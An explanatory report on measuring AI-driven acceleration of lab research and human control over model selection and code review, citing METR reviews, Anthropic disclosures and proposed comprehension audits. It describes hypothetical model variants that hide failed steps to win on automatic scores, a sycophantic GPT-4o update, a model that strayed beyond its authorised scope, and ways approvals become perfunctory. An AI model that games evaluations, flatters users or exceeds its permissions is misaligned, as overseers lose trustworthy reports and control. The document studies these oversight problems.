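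Second, the result depends on how much of the doubling AI has to cause. On the additive reading of METR's figures, AI multiplies the pace by about 1.67 and other causes account for the rest, so a rule requiring AI alone to double the pace of progress would not yet apply. But "plausibly attributable" is a lower standard, and an 80% share probably meets it.

Finally, Anthropic can cross the threshold if it expects the pace of progress to double, even if it hasn't measured a doubling. A company that forecasts its next models well should therefore report crossing the threshold before an outside evaluator can confirm that the pace has doubled.

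Anthropic's own statements moved closer to the threshold over the autumn. Its public risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration below a factor of two. Brinsa compares this with the private version, whose central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

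| When | Source | Anthropic's pace relative to the past |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Public risk report | Faster, but by less than 2 times |
| August 2026 | Private risk report | Just under 2 times, possibly more |
| September 2026 | System card for Claude Opus 5.5, as thezvi reports it | At least 1.5 times |
| By November 2026 | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| November 2026 | METR | 1.9 times on the AECI, about 2 overall |

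"Less than two" is accurate for 1.97 but misleading, because a reader would not guess how close it was. According to KSL, METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also tiny next to the uncertainty in these estimates. With a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, neither "below two" nor "above two" has much support. A company that waits until its best estimate passes the line has about an even chance of having already crossed it. It would be safer to prepare as soon as crossing becomes plausible.

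METR applied something like this standard in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives.

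Anthropic has since changed its position. Cotra quotes the company as stating, in its filing for a sale of shares in the first week of November, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez then reported that Anthropic says in the latest version of the filing that it has crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. According to her, Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications. McCandlish has promised a report on the speed of the company's progress, which is also to cover where it stands against its safety policy and what new security steps it is taking.

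### The review of May 2026

In the spring, METR had already disputed Anthropic's reasoning about automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the company's February risk report. METR wrote one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, although it agreed with that conclusion on other grounds.

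Apart from the flaws in the staff survey, METR's main criticism was that the argument overlooked acceleration before full automation. That criticism looks stronger now, because METR found in the autumn that the pace of progress had roughly doubled while people still directed the work. Checking only whether AI can replace researchers would not reveal such a speedup. The February report also covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was already using when METR's review appeared.

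### Who can check the figures

These reviews show that evaluators with more access to a company can sometimes publish less of what they find. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions. The acceleration team saw far more but could publish far less of what mattered. Evaluators with little access may have nothing sensitive to withhold, while those with excellent access can end up asking the public to trust conclusions whose evidence they can't publish.

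Embedded evaluators are the next step in access. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators a continuing place inside the company. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish describes this as separate from METR's project, which began earlier in the year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's October share filing as keeping the commitment, although Anthropic leaves any wider slowing of development to the industry as a whole.

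Embedded evaluators could measure the pace every few months with the same method to show whether it is still rising. They could also compare a company's private estimates with the ones it plans to publish, and catch cases where it reports "less than two" but its private estimate is 1.97. They won't solve the problem of trust if the company can still redact the evaluators' reasons.

Confidential reporting to governments would help with that. Chan and colleagues suggest it for capital share and the division of compute, and it would also suit estimates of acceleration. Officials with their own technical staff could read METR's full report and state publicly whether the evidence supports its conclusions, without releasing the evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could do this too. thezvi wants the US Congress to see the full report and supports the idea of a subpoena, which would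 not depend on Anthropic's consent.

American securities law already makes a company liable for material misstatements in the documents it files to sell shares, so Anthropic's statement about its threshold in such a document carries legal risks that a blog post might not. But the law protects investors, and much that matters for safety may not be material to them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about such risks. The act doesn't prescribe a way to measure the pace of progress or set a limit on it. A company has to explain how it applies a twofold threshold only if it has written one into its framework, so companies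 without one have much less to report.

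## Who chooses which model variants are kept and deployed

To find out who chooses the models that a company keeps, an investigator has to follow model variants from the first idea to release or deletion, because the pace of progress doesn't show it.

### From idea to release

A variant must pass a series of selection decisions to reach the public, and most candidates are rejected along the way. The idea behind it must be given computing power, the training run must be continued despite poor early results, and one of the saved checkpoints must look better than the rest. The company may then use the model for its own research, release it to customers, or both, and can still withdraw it later.

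Each of these decisions involves four jobs: setting the criterion, generating and ranking the candidates, making the choice, and rejecting them all if none is good enough. A student who trains three small models and keeps her favourite does all four. At a large lab, the jobs can be divided among different people, AI systems and fixed rules. The table follows one variant through an imaginary lab.

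| Decision | Sets the criterion | Generates or ranks candidates | Chooses | Could refuse them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which idea gets compute | Research lead | AI agents | Research lead | Research lead |
| Which run continues | Engineer who wrote a stopping rule last year | Automatic score | Stopping rule | Engineer on call |
| Which checkpoint to keep | Team that picked the benchmarks | AI grader | AI grader | The team, if anyone looks |
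| Which model staff use | Head of research | Evaluation team | Head of research | Security team |
| Which model to release or withdraw | Executives | Evaluation team, with a memo drafted by AI | Chief executive | Board |

People set every criterion in this lab and approved the release, but no person compared the checkpoints. Whether people chose the model therefore depends on whether "choosing" means setting the criteria, comparing the checkpoints, or approving the release.

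Ranking the candidates can matter more than making the final choice. If agents rank 40 ideas and the research lead reads only the top five, she cannot choose any of the other 35, however good her judgement is. The power to reject every candidate matters most when they all share a flaw, because someone who has to pick one can only decide which flawed model to keep.

The choice of which model to use internally may have the greatest effect on later models, though it is easy to overlook. A model that writes training code and grades candidate models helps shape its successors even if no customer uses it. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic kept its unreleased Model 2 for internal use only. The company described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, although it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month's progress. thezvi guesses that the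 index understates the model's capability because Anthropic left out general skills the model didn't need for its purpose. If so, Anthropic chose this model by a different criterion than it uses for its products, which nobody could have learned from its releases.

### Breeding and automatic selection

Evolution needs variation, inheritance and selection, and AI development has all three. Model variants differ, new ones inherit weights, data, code or training methods from old ones, and labs discard most variants. It is still unclear whether anyone intends the direction in which the models change.

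A breeder who wants calmer dogs judges each litter by that goal, and can change the goal if the calmest puppies turn out to be deaf. In the wild, traits that help animals leave more offspring become more common without anyone intending it. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin described an intermediate case he called unconscious selection, in which owners who each try to keep the best animals can transform a breed over many generations without meaning to.

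A researcher who reads a hundred conversations and keeps the checkpoint that most readily admits its mistakes is selecting as a breeder does. A program that keeps whichever checkpoint scores highest is closer to natural selection, although a person chose the score and can replace it. User demand can work like Darwin's unconscious selection. If customers each choose the assistant they find most pleasant, companies have a reason to keep making assistants more pleasant, which may lead the assistants to flatter users even though nobody asked for that.

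In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the automatic evaluations had looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. People made that decision, but they gave more weight to scores and user preferences than to the expert testers' judgement.

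An automatic score can also spread a trait that nobody wants. Suppose a lab trains 1,000 variants, and 50 of them (5%) have picked up a habit of hiding failed steps in their reports. The honest variants average 50 points on the lab's test, and the others average 60 because the test misses the failures they hide. Within each group, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, variants with the habit will take about 36% of the top ten places. If 36% of the next 1,000 variants inherit the habit, they will take about 90% of the next top ten places.

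A person who chooses from the top ten could still reject these variants in the first round, but only if she knew to look for the habit. By the second round she might have just one honest variant to choose from. An AI grader that reads the reports could catch the habit when a simple score would not, but it could also miss it too, particularly if it descends from the same line of models.

### Automatic selection before language models

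Researchers let programs select models long before language models existed. In early stopping, already common in the 1990s, a program regularly tests a model on data held back from training and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest error. Population-based training, which DeepMind published in 2017, trains many models at once, replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger ones, and varies the copies' settings.

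Successive halving, another method from the 2010s, shows why automatic selection is attractive. Suppose a researcher wants to compare 1,024 combinations of settings. A program trains each with one unit of computing, discards the worse half, and gives each remaining combination twice as much in the next round. Every round uses 1,024 units, so picking a winner takes ten rounds and 10,240 units. Giving all 1,024 combinations the 512 units that each of the last two gets in the final round would take 524,288 units, about 51 times as many. However, the program may discard a combination that starts slowly but would have won.

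The baseline for automatic selection is therefore above zero. If a lab reported that machines now discard 99% of its variants, the figure might have been just as high in 2018. An increase would be more informative, especially if the lab counted fixed rules and AI judgements separately. The distinction matters because a researcher can predict what a stopping rule will do by reading it, while an AI system that decides which of two training recipes is more promising exercises discretion that used to belong to people. The subject of the choice matters too. Few people would object to a program picking the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step, but people might object to one picking how the model responds to someone in distress.

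### Asking about high-stakes decisions

The seventh metric that Chan and colleagues propose is a survey about particular high-stakes decisions. These could include setting research priorities, launching or scaling up a training run, dividing compute among teams, and deploying a model. For each decision, or each category of decision, researchers would mark every statement that applies:

- AI generated the options that people chose from.
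- AI provided analysis or summarised data that informed the decision.
- AI drafted the documents about the decision.
- People adopted AI's recommendations without significant changes.
- AI raised a risk or concern that changed the decision.

They would also rate how crucial AI was to the decision and describe how people oversaw it.

These questions distinguish kinds of AI involvement that a single automation share would combine. For example, AI might write up a choice that a team had already made, or it might supply all three options and recommend the one the team adopts. AI could have written the whole memo in either case, but it influenced the choice only in the second.

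The suggested questions cover two of the four jobs well, ranking the variants and choosing among them. None directly covers who set the criterion or whether anyone could have refused every option, so a company interested in selection should add questions about both.

Chan and colleagues suggest building the survey into approval processes that companies already have, such as the sign-off for a training run. Staff would then answer while they still remember the decision. But the survey would miss decisions that don't need a sign-off, as when a program discards 900 checkpoints overnight. A company could cover these cases by sampling, for instance by choosing 50 discarded variants at random each month and asking how each came to be discarded.

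The answers would be subjective, and researchers might understate AI's part to protect their reputations. Someone who spent a week on a decision may not want to report that she ended up adopting AI's original recommendation. An auditor could check some answers by comparing that recommendation with the final decision. The survey also doesn't measure the quality of decisions, so a lab that lets AI make many poor choices would look highly automated, even though its models might improve more slowly as a result.

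Chan and colleagues include this metric among those that companies could report to governments in confidence, because the answers could reveal a company's strategy. They suggest that independent organisations design the questions, which would also make companies' answers easier to compare.

### What AI may do without approval

Their fourteenth metric concerns policy instead of practice. A company would list the actions its AI systems can take and the human review each one requires, if any, along with notable exceptions. They give the examples of changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models, and gaining access to sensitive systems or data.

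Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of such lists as moderate to high, because a company that uses agents already has to decide what they may do. The main work is to collect the permissions from different teams and keep the list up to date. A full list could expose security weaknesses, but a summary would be less sensitive. For example, a company could disclose that agents are not allowed to change production code on their own, but not describe the controls that stop them.

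A formal requirement for approval may have little effect in practice. If agents send one engineer 400 requests in an eight-hour day, she has at most 72 seconds on average for each, yet the company could truthfully report that a person approves every request. Chan and colleagues warn that approval can be perfunctory and that companies might grant exceptions easily.

The level of detail is also hard to get right. If agents may start any training run that costs less than $10,000, they could start 1,000 runs and spend nearly $10 million without asking anyone. A limit on total spending would prevent this, but it would make the list harder to compare with those of companies that set different limits.

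For selection, the list needs some actions that are missing from Chan and colleagues' examples, such as stopping a run and deleting a checkpoint. Most selection consists of discarding variants, and an agent with no permission to deploy anything could still eliminate every candidate except the one it favours. A company may not think to require approval for discarding, because losing a good variant seems less dangerous than releasing a bad one.

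Giving AI systems more permissions doesn't always call for more oversight. If they make a certain kind of decision far more reliably than people do, letting them make it alone could be safer. A company that gives this reason for removing people from a decision should be able to show the error rates.

### Two out of ten halvings

Suppose AI reduces 1,024 candidates to four, and a person picks one of them to deploy. The company could truthfully say that a person chose every model it deployed, but this would leave out most of the selection, which AI did.

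The narrowing share puts a number on the human part. Going from 1,024 candidates to one takes ten halvings, because 2^10 is 1,024. AI made eight of them when it reduced the field to four, and the person made the last two. In general, if people reduce *a* candidates to *b* at their stage of a process that reduces *N* candidates to one,

narrowing share = log₂(*a*/*b*) / log₂(*N*).

Here that is 2/10, or 20%. If people step in at several stages, their halvings add up.

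Counting discarded candidates would give a very different answer. The person discarded three of the 1,023 rejected candidates, or 0.3%. If she had instead made the first cut, from 1,024 to 256, and left the rest to AI, she would have discarded 768, or 75%. Both cuts keep one candidate in four, so they count equally in the narrowing share.

| Process | Halvings by people | Narrowing share |
|---|---:|---:|
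| AI cuts 1,024 to 4, and a person picks one | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| A person cuts 1,024 to 256, and AI picks one | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| AI cuts 1,024 to 1, and a person approves it | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| AI cuts 1,048,576 to 4, and a person picks one | 2 of 20 | 10% |

The last row shows how easily the measure can change for no good reason. An agent could produce a million candidates by making about a thousand slight variants of each of the original 1,024. The person would face much the same choice, but her share would fall by half. A company would need to group near-identical candidates before counting them.

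The measure also doesn't account for who set the criterion. At one lab, people might spend months writing the tests that AI uses to eliminate the first 1,020 candidates, while at another, AI might write the tests as well. The narrowing share is 20% at both, though people have much more control at the first.

The measure also gives too little weight to the power to reject every model. If the person choosing among four models could also answer "none of these", she would have five possible answers, and her share of the narrowing would rise only to about 23%. Yet when all four models are dangerous, only that fifth answer could keep a dangerous model from the public. In the third row, the person's share is zero even if she would have stopped the release at any sign of a problem.

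The four finalists may also be so similar that the choice hardly matters, or the person may take the one that AI ranked first. The narrowing share shows where in the process people made a choice, but we need other evidence to tell whether the choice was really theirs.

### When people change 3% of recommendations

The override rate is the proportion of AI recommendations that people reject or materially change. If an AI system makes 200 recommendations about which runs to continue and which checkpoints to keep, and staff materially change six of them, the override rate is 3%.

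If staff change only six of 200 recommendations, the recommendations might be excellent, or staff might be approving them without much thought. The overall override rate of 3% could also hide careful attention to the decisions that matter. If 190 recommendations were routine and ten were important, and all six changes were to important ones, staff overrode 60% of the important recommendations. A company should therefore report override rates separately for decisions with different stakes.

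The company can give the same evidence to other qualified people, without the AI's recommendation, and ask them to decide. This can help show whether staff accept the AI's recommendations because they are good or because they defer to it. Suppose the other people disagree with the AI in 50 of the 200 cases (25%). Staff changed only six recommendations, so at least 44 went through that someone deciding independently would have decided differently, which would suggest deference.

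Some disagreement is normal, even among experts. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of them. The company therefore needs two people to decide each case independently, so that it can compare their decisions with each other as well as with AI's. If the two people also disagree 25% of the time, many of the cases are probably close, and accepting AI's suggestion may be a sensible way to settle them. If they disagree only 5% of the time, AI is making choices that most staff would not make themselves, and staff are approving them.

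Deferring to a recommendation can be right, because it may come with a good argument that the independent reviewers didn't think of, or the reviewers may know less about the project. The company could check by running a few of the disputed variants both ways, although this would use computing power.

The reviewers also have to be properly blind. An AI-written summary of the results would influence what they notice, so they need the underlying data. The margin of sampling error on the 25% would be about six percentage points either way with 200 cases, and about 13 with 40. High-stakes decisions are rare, so a lab might need years to collect enough for a precise figure.

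A more direct test would replace the AI's first choice with its second in a practice exercise. If staff change only 3% of the altered recommendations, the same share as for real ones, they are probably not doing their own comparison of the candidates.

Anthropic has reported how often its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude in the middle of a task. This is close to an override rate, but it covers tasks in general, not selection decisions specifically. The rate had been falling steadily for a year by June 2026. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judges these sessions, counting one as a success if Claude clearly completed the task without needing correction.

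Such a large improvement most likely comes from better models, since people would notice if agents kept failing at tasks like repairing crashed training jobs. But the recorded success rate could also rise without any improvement in the work if staff stopped checking it and so made fewer corrections. This is a bigger problem for selection decisions than for repairs, because a job stays crashed if the repair is wrong, while a team may never learn that it discarded the better of two checkpoints.

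### What the companies have disclosed

Public evidence suggests that people still make the largest selection decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic. It contains very little about the smaller ones.

OpenAI says that people set research priorities, judge results and decide on deployment. This covers the first and last steps of the research process and some of those in between. The statement could be true even if agents ranked the results that people choose from, and OpenAI gives no numbers with it.

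Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. The Indian Express concludes from this that human researchers remain in control of the process, which may well be true but doesn't follow. An AI assistant that decides which five of 40 ideas a researcher sees has a great deal of influence over what the lab builds. The summary of METR's data that thezvi reproduces doesn't mention a log of selection decisions, but Anthropic redacted the detailed version.

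Anthropic wrote in June that as agents take over running experiments, people's work shifts to deciding which experiments are worth running. It lists choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends as areas where people still have an advantage, "for now". These are mostly selection decisions. Anthropic also compared next steps proposed by Claude with those proposed by researchers, which gives some evidence of how well AI might choose but doesn't measure how often AI makes these choices.

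In Anthropic's study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, people set the criterion and AI did most of the selecting. This was a single research project, not product development, but a lab could organise much larger projects the same way.

Anthropic's safety policy is the most relevant document on the power to refuse. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, gives senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that elects some of its directors) the chance to veto major advances in capability. In thezvi's view, such commitments are soft because Anthropic can change the policy at any time. Like a permission list, the policy shows who may refuse, but it is hard to evaluate a veto that nobody has used.

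OpenAI did refuse to release a model. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI gave up a product it had been preparing to sell, so this is stronger evidence of a working veto than any written policy.

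Neither illustrative measure would have captured this decision properly. A decision not to release one model involves no halving, so it adds nothing to the narrowing share. It would count as an override only if an AI system had recommended the release. A record of selection needs a separate count of refusals, along with the number of times someone considered a release.

The decision is also evidence about only the last step. A company can cancel a release and still select checkpoints automatically by score. It can also keep using a model internally after deciding not to sell it, and that model could help build its successors.

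Even if people keep making the final decisions, fewer people may be making them. Chan and colleagues warn that a lab with far fewer researchers could concentrate decisions about dangerous capabilities in the hands of a few people, with limited checks on them. A lab with ten researchers and thousands of agents may have fewer people who might object to a bad choice than a lab with 1,000 researchers, even if both have the same narrowing share and override rate.

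None of these disclosures includes data on individual selection decisions, such as how many candidates a company considered, who ranked them and how often people overruled the ranking. CSET calls the companies' releases about automated research "patchy, voluntary", and they cover selection especially thinly. A useful disclosure could be short. For each released model, a company might report, for example, that it started with 1,024 candidates, that fixed rules eliminated 900, AI graders 120 and people three, and that a named committee could have rejected them all. This would reveal something about the scale of the company's experiments but nothing about how it trains its models.

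### Which measures bear on selection

A measure is directly relevant to selection if it concerns real decisions about model variants and helps show who did the four jobs. Most measures of automation are of little use by that standard, including several that are good at measuring how much work AI does.

| Rank | Measure | What it reveals about selection |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Survey of high-stakes decisions | AI's part in particular decisions |
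| 2 | Blind re-decisions | Whether people would have chosen differently without AI's advice |
| 3 | Narrowing share | How much of the reduction people carried out |
| 4 | Override rate | How often people depart from AI's recommendations |
| 5 | AI permission lists | Which decisions AI may make alone, on paper |
| 6 | Comprehension tests | Whether people know enough to choose well |
| 7 | Ratings of automation, by category of work | AI's part in planning and prioritising |
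| 8 | Experiments on choosing ideas or next steps | Whether AI could choose well |
| 9 | Time tracking and general staff surveys | Time spent deciding, or opinions about AI's help |
| 10 | Defect rates, and tests for sabotage or misalignment | How risky it would be to rely on AI's choices |
| 11 | Headcount and division of compute | How many people could choose, and what resources AI has |
| 12 | Pace of progress, agent counts, capital share and share of code | Almost nothing |

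The order of the first four is debatable. The survey comes first because it is the only one that could cover all four jobs, if companies added the missing questions. An investigator who distrusted the company's staff could reasonably put blind re-decisions first, since they don't depend on what people say about their own behaviour. The narrowing share ranks above the override rate because it includes candidates that AI eliminated before recommending any. If AI discards 1,020 candidates and recommends one of the last four, a person who overrides it can still choose only from the other three.

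Ratings of automation would rise if companies rated selection decisions separately. If deciding which checkpoints to keep had its own entry, a rating of AL5 (fully autonomous) would be a clear sign that people no longer made that choice, even if it changed the overall percentage by less than one point.

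## Whether people understand what they approve

An approval gives people control over a decision only if they know enough to spot a reason to refuse. Suppose an agent changes the filter that selects a model's training data and attaches a one-page summary. An engineer reads the summary and clicks "approve". The company's records show that a person made the decision, but not whether she only read the summary or also tested the filter on a thousand examples.

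### More code than people can read

By March 2026, each Anthropic engineer was producing three times as much code as a year earlier, and review had become a bottleneck, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). In response, the company introduced a tool that sends several AI agents to look for bugs in each pull request. The share of pull requests that received substantive review comments then rose from 16% to 54%. The tool cannot approve changes, so humans still make that decision.

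The increase suggests that human reviewers had been missing a lot, but it doesn't show that people read more of the code, because the 54% presumably includes the tool's own comments. In one case, the tool flagged a one-line change that would have broken the login system of a live service, and the engineer admitted that they would not have caught it alone. In the announcement, which also advertises the tool, Anthropic adds that engineers mark less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. This is reassuring if the engineers check the findings, but the figure would be just as low if they accepted them without checking.

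Three months later, Anthropic still described human review as a bottleneck, although Claude now reviewed proposed changes before anyone merged them. An automated reviewer can find bugs quickly, but the person who approves the change still has to understand it.

Review of public code is also under strain. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, although this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. For accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

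By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI, and to 46% for the rest. But the median regular contributor was submitting 2.83 times as much code, which even at 46% of the old rate would attract about 1.3 times as many comments as before. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an average over all the projects, but it suggests that reviewers are making about as much effort as before and spreading it over far more code. Part of the fall may be harmless, for instance if automated tools now catch simple faults before a person looks.

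A rule that one person must approve every change doesn't adjust to the amount of code being written. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI. They list unchanged review requirements among the ways that safety margins can shrink unnoticed as the volume of code grows. The researchers worked from public descriptions of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so they could identify weak points but not observe how often anything goes wrong at these companies.

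### Losing touch with the work

Reviewers who do less of the work themselves may also lose the knowledge they need to recognise a mistake, as Chan and colleagues warn.

An experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, somewhat supports this worry. Software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster. The experiment studied people learning something new, so it doesn't show that experts forget what they already know. But even a lab's most experienced staff have to keep learning new parts of its code, because it changes constantly.

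Some researchers say they have already lost track of their work. One Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote that he barely looks at raw code, and that researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of work that models drive. Bodkin and colleagues collected these individual statements to support their proposal, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

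Existing code can also mislead agents and reviewers. Help Net Security explains that both use the codebase to judge what is normal. If agents never test what happens when a data file is empty, then after a year of agent-written code, the missing test will look normal to reviewers and agents alike.

### Deferring to automated advice

Even a reviewer with enough time and knowledge may accept a wrong answer because a machine suggested it. An agent usually submits its work with an explanation of what it did and why. According to Help Net Security, reviewers who read this explanation tend to accept it, which makes their review less independent.

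Medicine provides an experimental example. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. The researchers made its suggestions right on the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong on 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
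|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that checked their work only in those cases would not have learned that some of them depended on the machine far more than others. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group erred in more than half of those cases.

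The most experienced group had only five members, and choosing the wrong category doesn't always mean missing a cancer. Reviewing code or training results is also a different skill, so the percentages don't apply to an AI lab, though the mechanism probably does. A researcher who approves changes to code she has never worked on is more like the inexperienced radiologists than the experienced ones.

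A lab could reduce deference by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's account, as in the blind re-decisions that can help interpret an override rate. Making reviewers accountable for their decisions may also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable checked automated advice more and deferred to it less.

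### Tracing faults back to their review

Chan and colleagues' ninth metric, the oversight effectiveness retrospective, measures what review has missed. A company samples the code, experiments and analyses that AI produced and records how much human and automated review each one received. It then records any defects found later, how severe they were and how long they took to find. If people keep finding serious defects months after approval, the reviews are probably not working.

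The results can be badly misleading if the company simply counts known faults. Suppose agents produce 200 pieces of work of similar difficulty. Staff review half of them closely and half lightly, and each half really contains 20 faults.

| | Close review | Light review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pieces of work | 100 | 100 |
| Actual faults | 20 | 20 |
| Faults found in review | 15 | 3 |
| Faults that surface in the next three months | 2 | 7 |
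| Total known faults | 17 | 10 |
| Faults still hidden | 3 | 10 |

The company can't see the rows for actual and hidden faults, only the 17 known faults in the closely reviewed work and the 10 in the rest. The lightly reviewed work has fewer known faults only because reviewers checked it less closely, but the company might conclude that light review is good enough.

The dates of discovery suggest the opposite, because seven faults escaped light review and were found later, compared with two that escaped close review. Even this comparison includes only faults that people noticed in use. A bug that crashes a training run will be found within hours, but one that makes a safety test slightly too easy may never be found.

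It would help to have experts inspect both groups a second time, with equal care. If they found 80% of the hidden faults, they would add about two faults to the first group and eight to the second. The totals would then be 19 and 18, close to the true numbers. The company should also assign some work to close or light review at random. Otherwise staff will probably send the riskiest work for close review, and that work may contain more faults because it is riskier.

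In a similar exercise on older code, Anthropic looked at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its website for customers, and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them before release. This is useful evidence that human review missed serious faults. But the exercise left out faults that never caused an incident, and it covered a product rather than model training.

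This metric takes the most effort of those that Chan and colleagues recommend companies use to track the effects on oversight. Their tenth metric, a count of attempts by AI systems to subvert research, takes less effort but has the same weakness, since it includes only detected attempts.

### An oral exam for research teams

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a more direct check called a comprehension audit, in which outside experts question a research team about its own work. Earlier researchers had suggested testing whether people's understanding stays above some minimum. Their proposal adds independent examiners and a consequence for failing.

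The auditors choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to a training recipe. They choose some at random and others because something looks wrong, such as logs in which people rarely questioned an agent's output. A contribution may consist of hundreds of commits spread over many pull requests, or hundreds of agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted the results have to answer for all of it, however much of it AI did.

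The auditors then study the code, data and records without telling the team. If they decide to go ahead, they give the team short notice of a meeting that lasts perhaps 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. The auditors may use AI to prepare, but must understand the work well enough to run the meeting themselves.

| Subject | Understanding required |
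|---|---|
| Architecture and design, how the software behaves, and the process behind the work | Thorough |
| Main findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity and evidence of care |
| What happens inside the model, and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

For each important question, at least one contributor must give an adequate answer, though different people can answer different questions. Someone must have understood the work when the team approved it, so the auditors compare the answers with documents from that time. A team that chose a poor experiment can still pass if it can explain what it did and why, because errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures of comprehension.

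Two invented cases, which Claude Fable generated and Bodkin and colleagues edited, illustrate the standard. In one, a team describes its system's architecture well but fails on a follow-up question. In the other, a team took a shortcut to meet a deadline and still passes because it understands the system, including the part it put off.

These audits could also reveal something about selection, because their questions about process cover research decisions and the trade-offs behind them. An auditor could ask why a team kept one checkpoint and discarded another. If the team says only that an agent ranked it first, the auditor could ask how the agent ranked them and what would have changed the order. If the team can't answer, the agent effectively made the choice and the team only approved it.

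### What a failed audit would stop

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps by a deadline, or fail. One critical gap is enough to fail. The team must then pause development of the contribution, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it, including releases for internal use, until the auditors confirm that people understand the work. After repeated failures, a whole department could lose its authority to release anything, and the company could have to withdraw earlier releases. The company can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold as if the team had failed.

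Suppose a team can't explain an AI-written data filter that the lab has used to train its next model. If the team needs two weeks to learn how the filter works and satisfy the auditors, the lab can't release the model or use it internally during those weeks. Teams would therefore have a strong reason not to let agents produce more than the team members can explain, so how quickly people learn would limit the pace of development.

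Bodkin and colleagues argue that the existing metrics can't provide such a brake. No automation share has a defined level above which the risk is excessive. If Claude's share of AL4 work rose from 26% to 60%, staff might still understand all of it, or they might already have lost track at 26%. The definition of AL4 requires a person to supervise, correct and approve the work, but not to understand it. The rate at which people intervene is a closer measure of understanding, but it doesn't distinguish someone who found an error by reading the code from someone who saw a test fail and told the agent to try again.

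Defect counts reflect the quality of oversight, but they come late. By the time a fault surfaces, the lab may have trained a model with the flawed code, and retraining may be the only fix. Before anyone knows whether the code contains a fault, an audit can reveal that nobody understands it.

This is a good argument against using an automation share to trigger a pause, but it doesn't make the other measures useless. The audits sample very few contributions, so the share of AI-led work in each team could help auditors decide where to look. Auditors also still have to draw a line somewhere, because they decide which gaps are critical.

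### Cost, cramming and how much understanding is enough

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits at one lab. Two auditors would work full time for about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours in total. The lab's staff would spend about 150 hours on it, including 132 hours in meetings that four people would each attend for an hour and a half. These figures exclude the time to train the auditors and give them access to the lab's systems.

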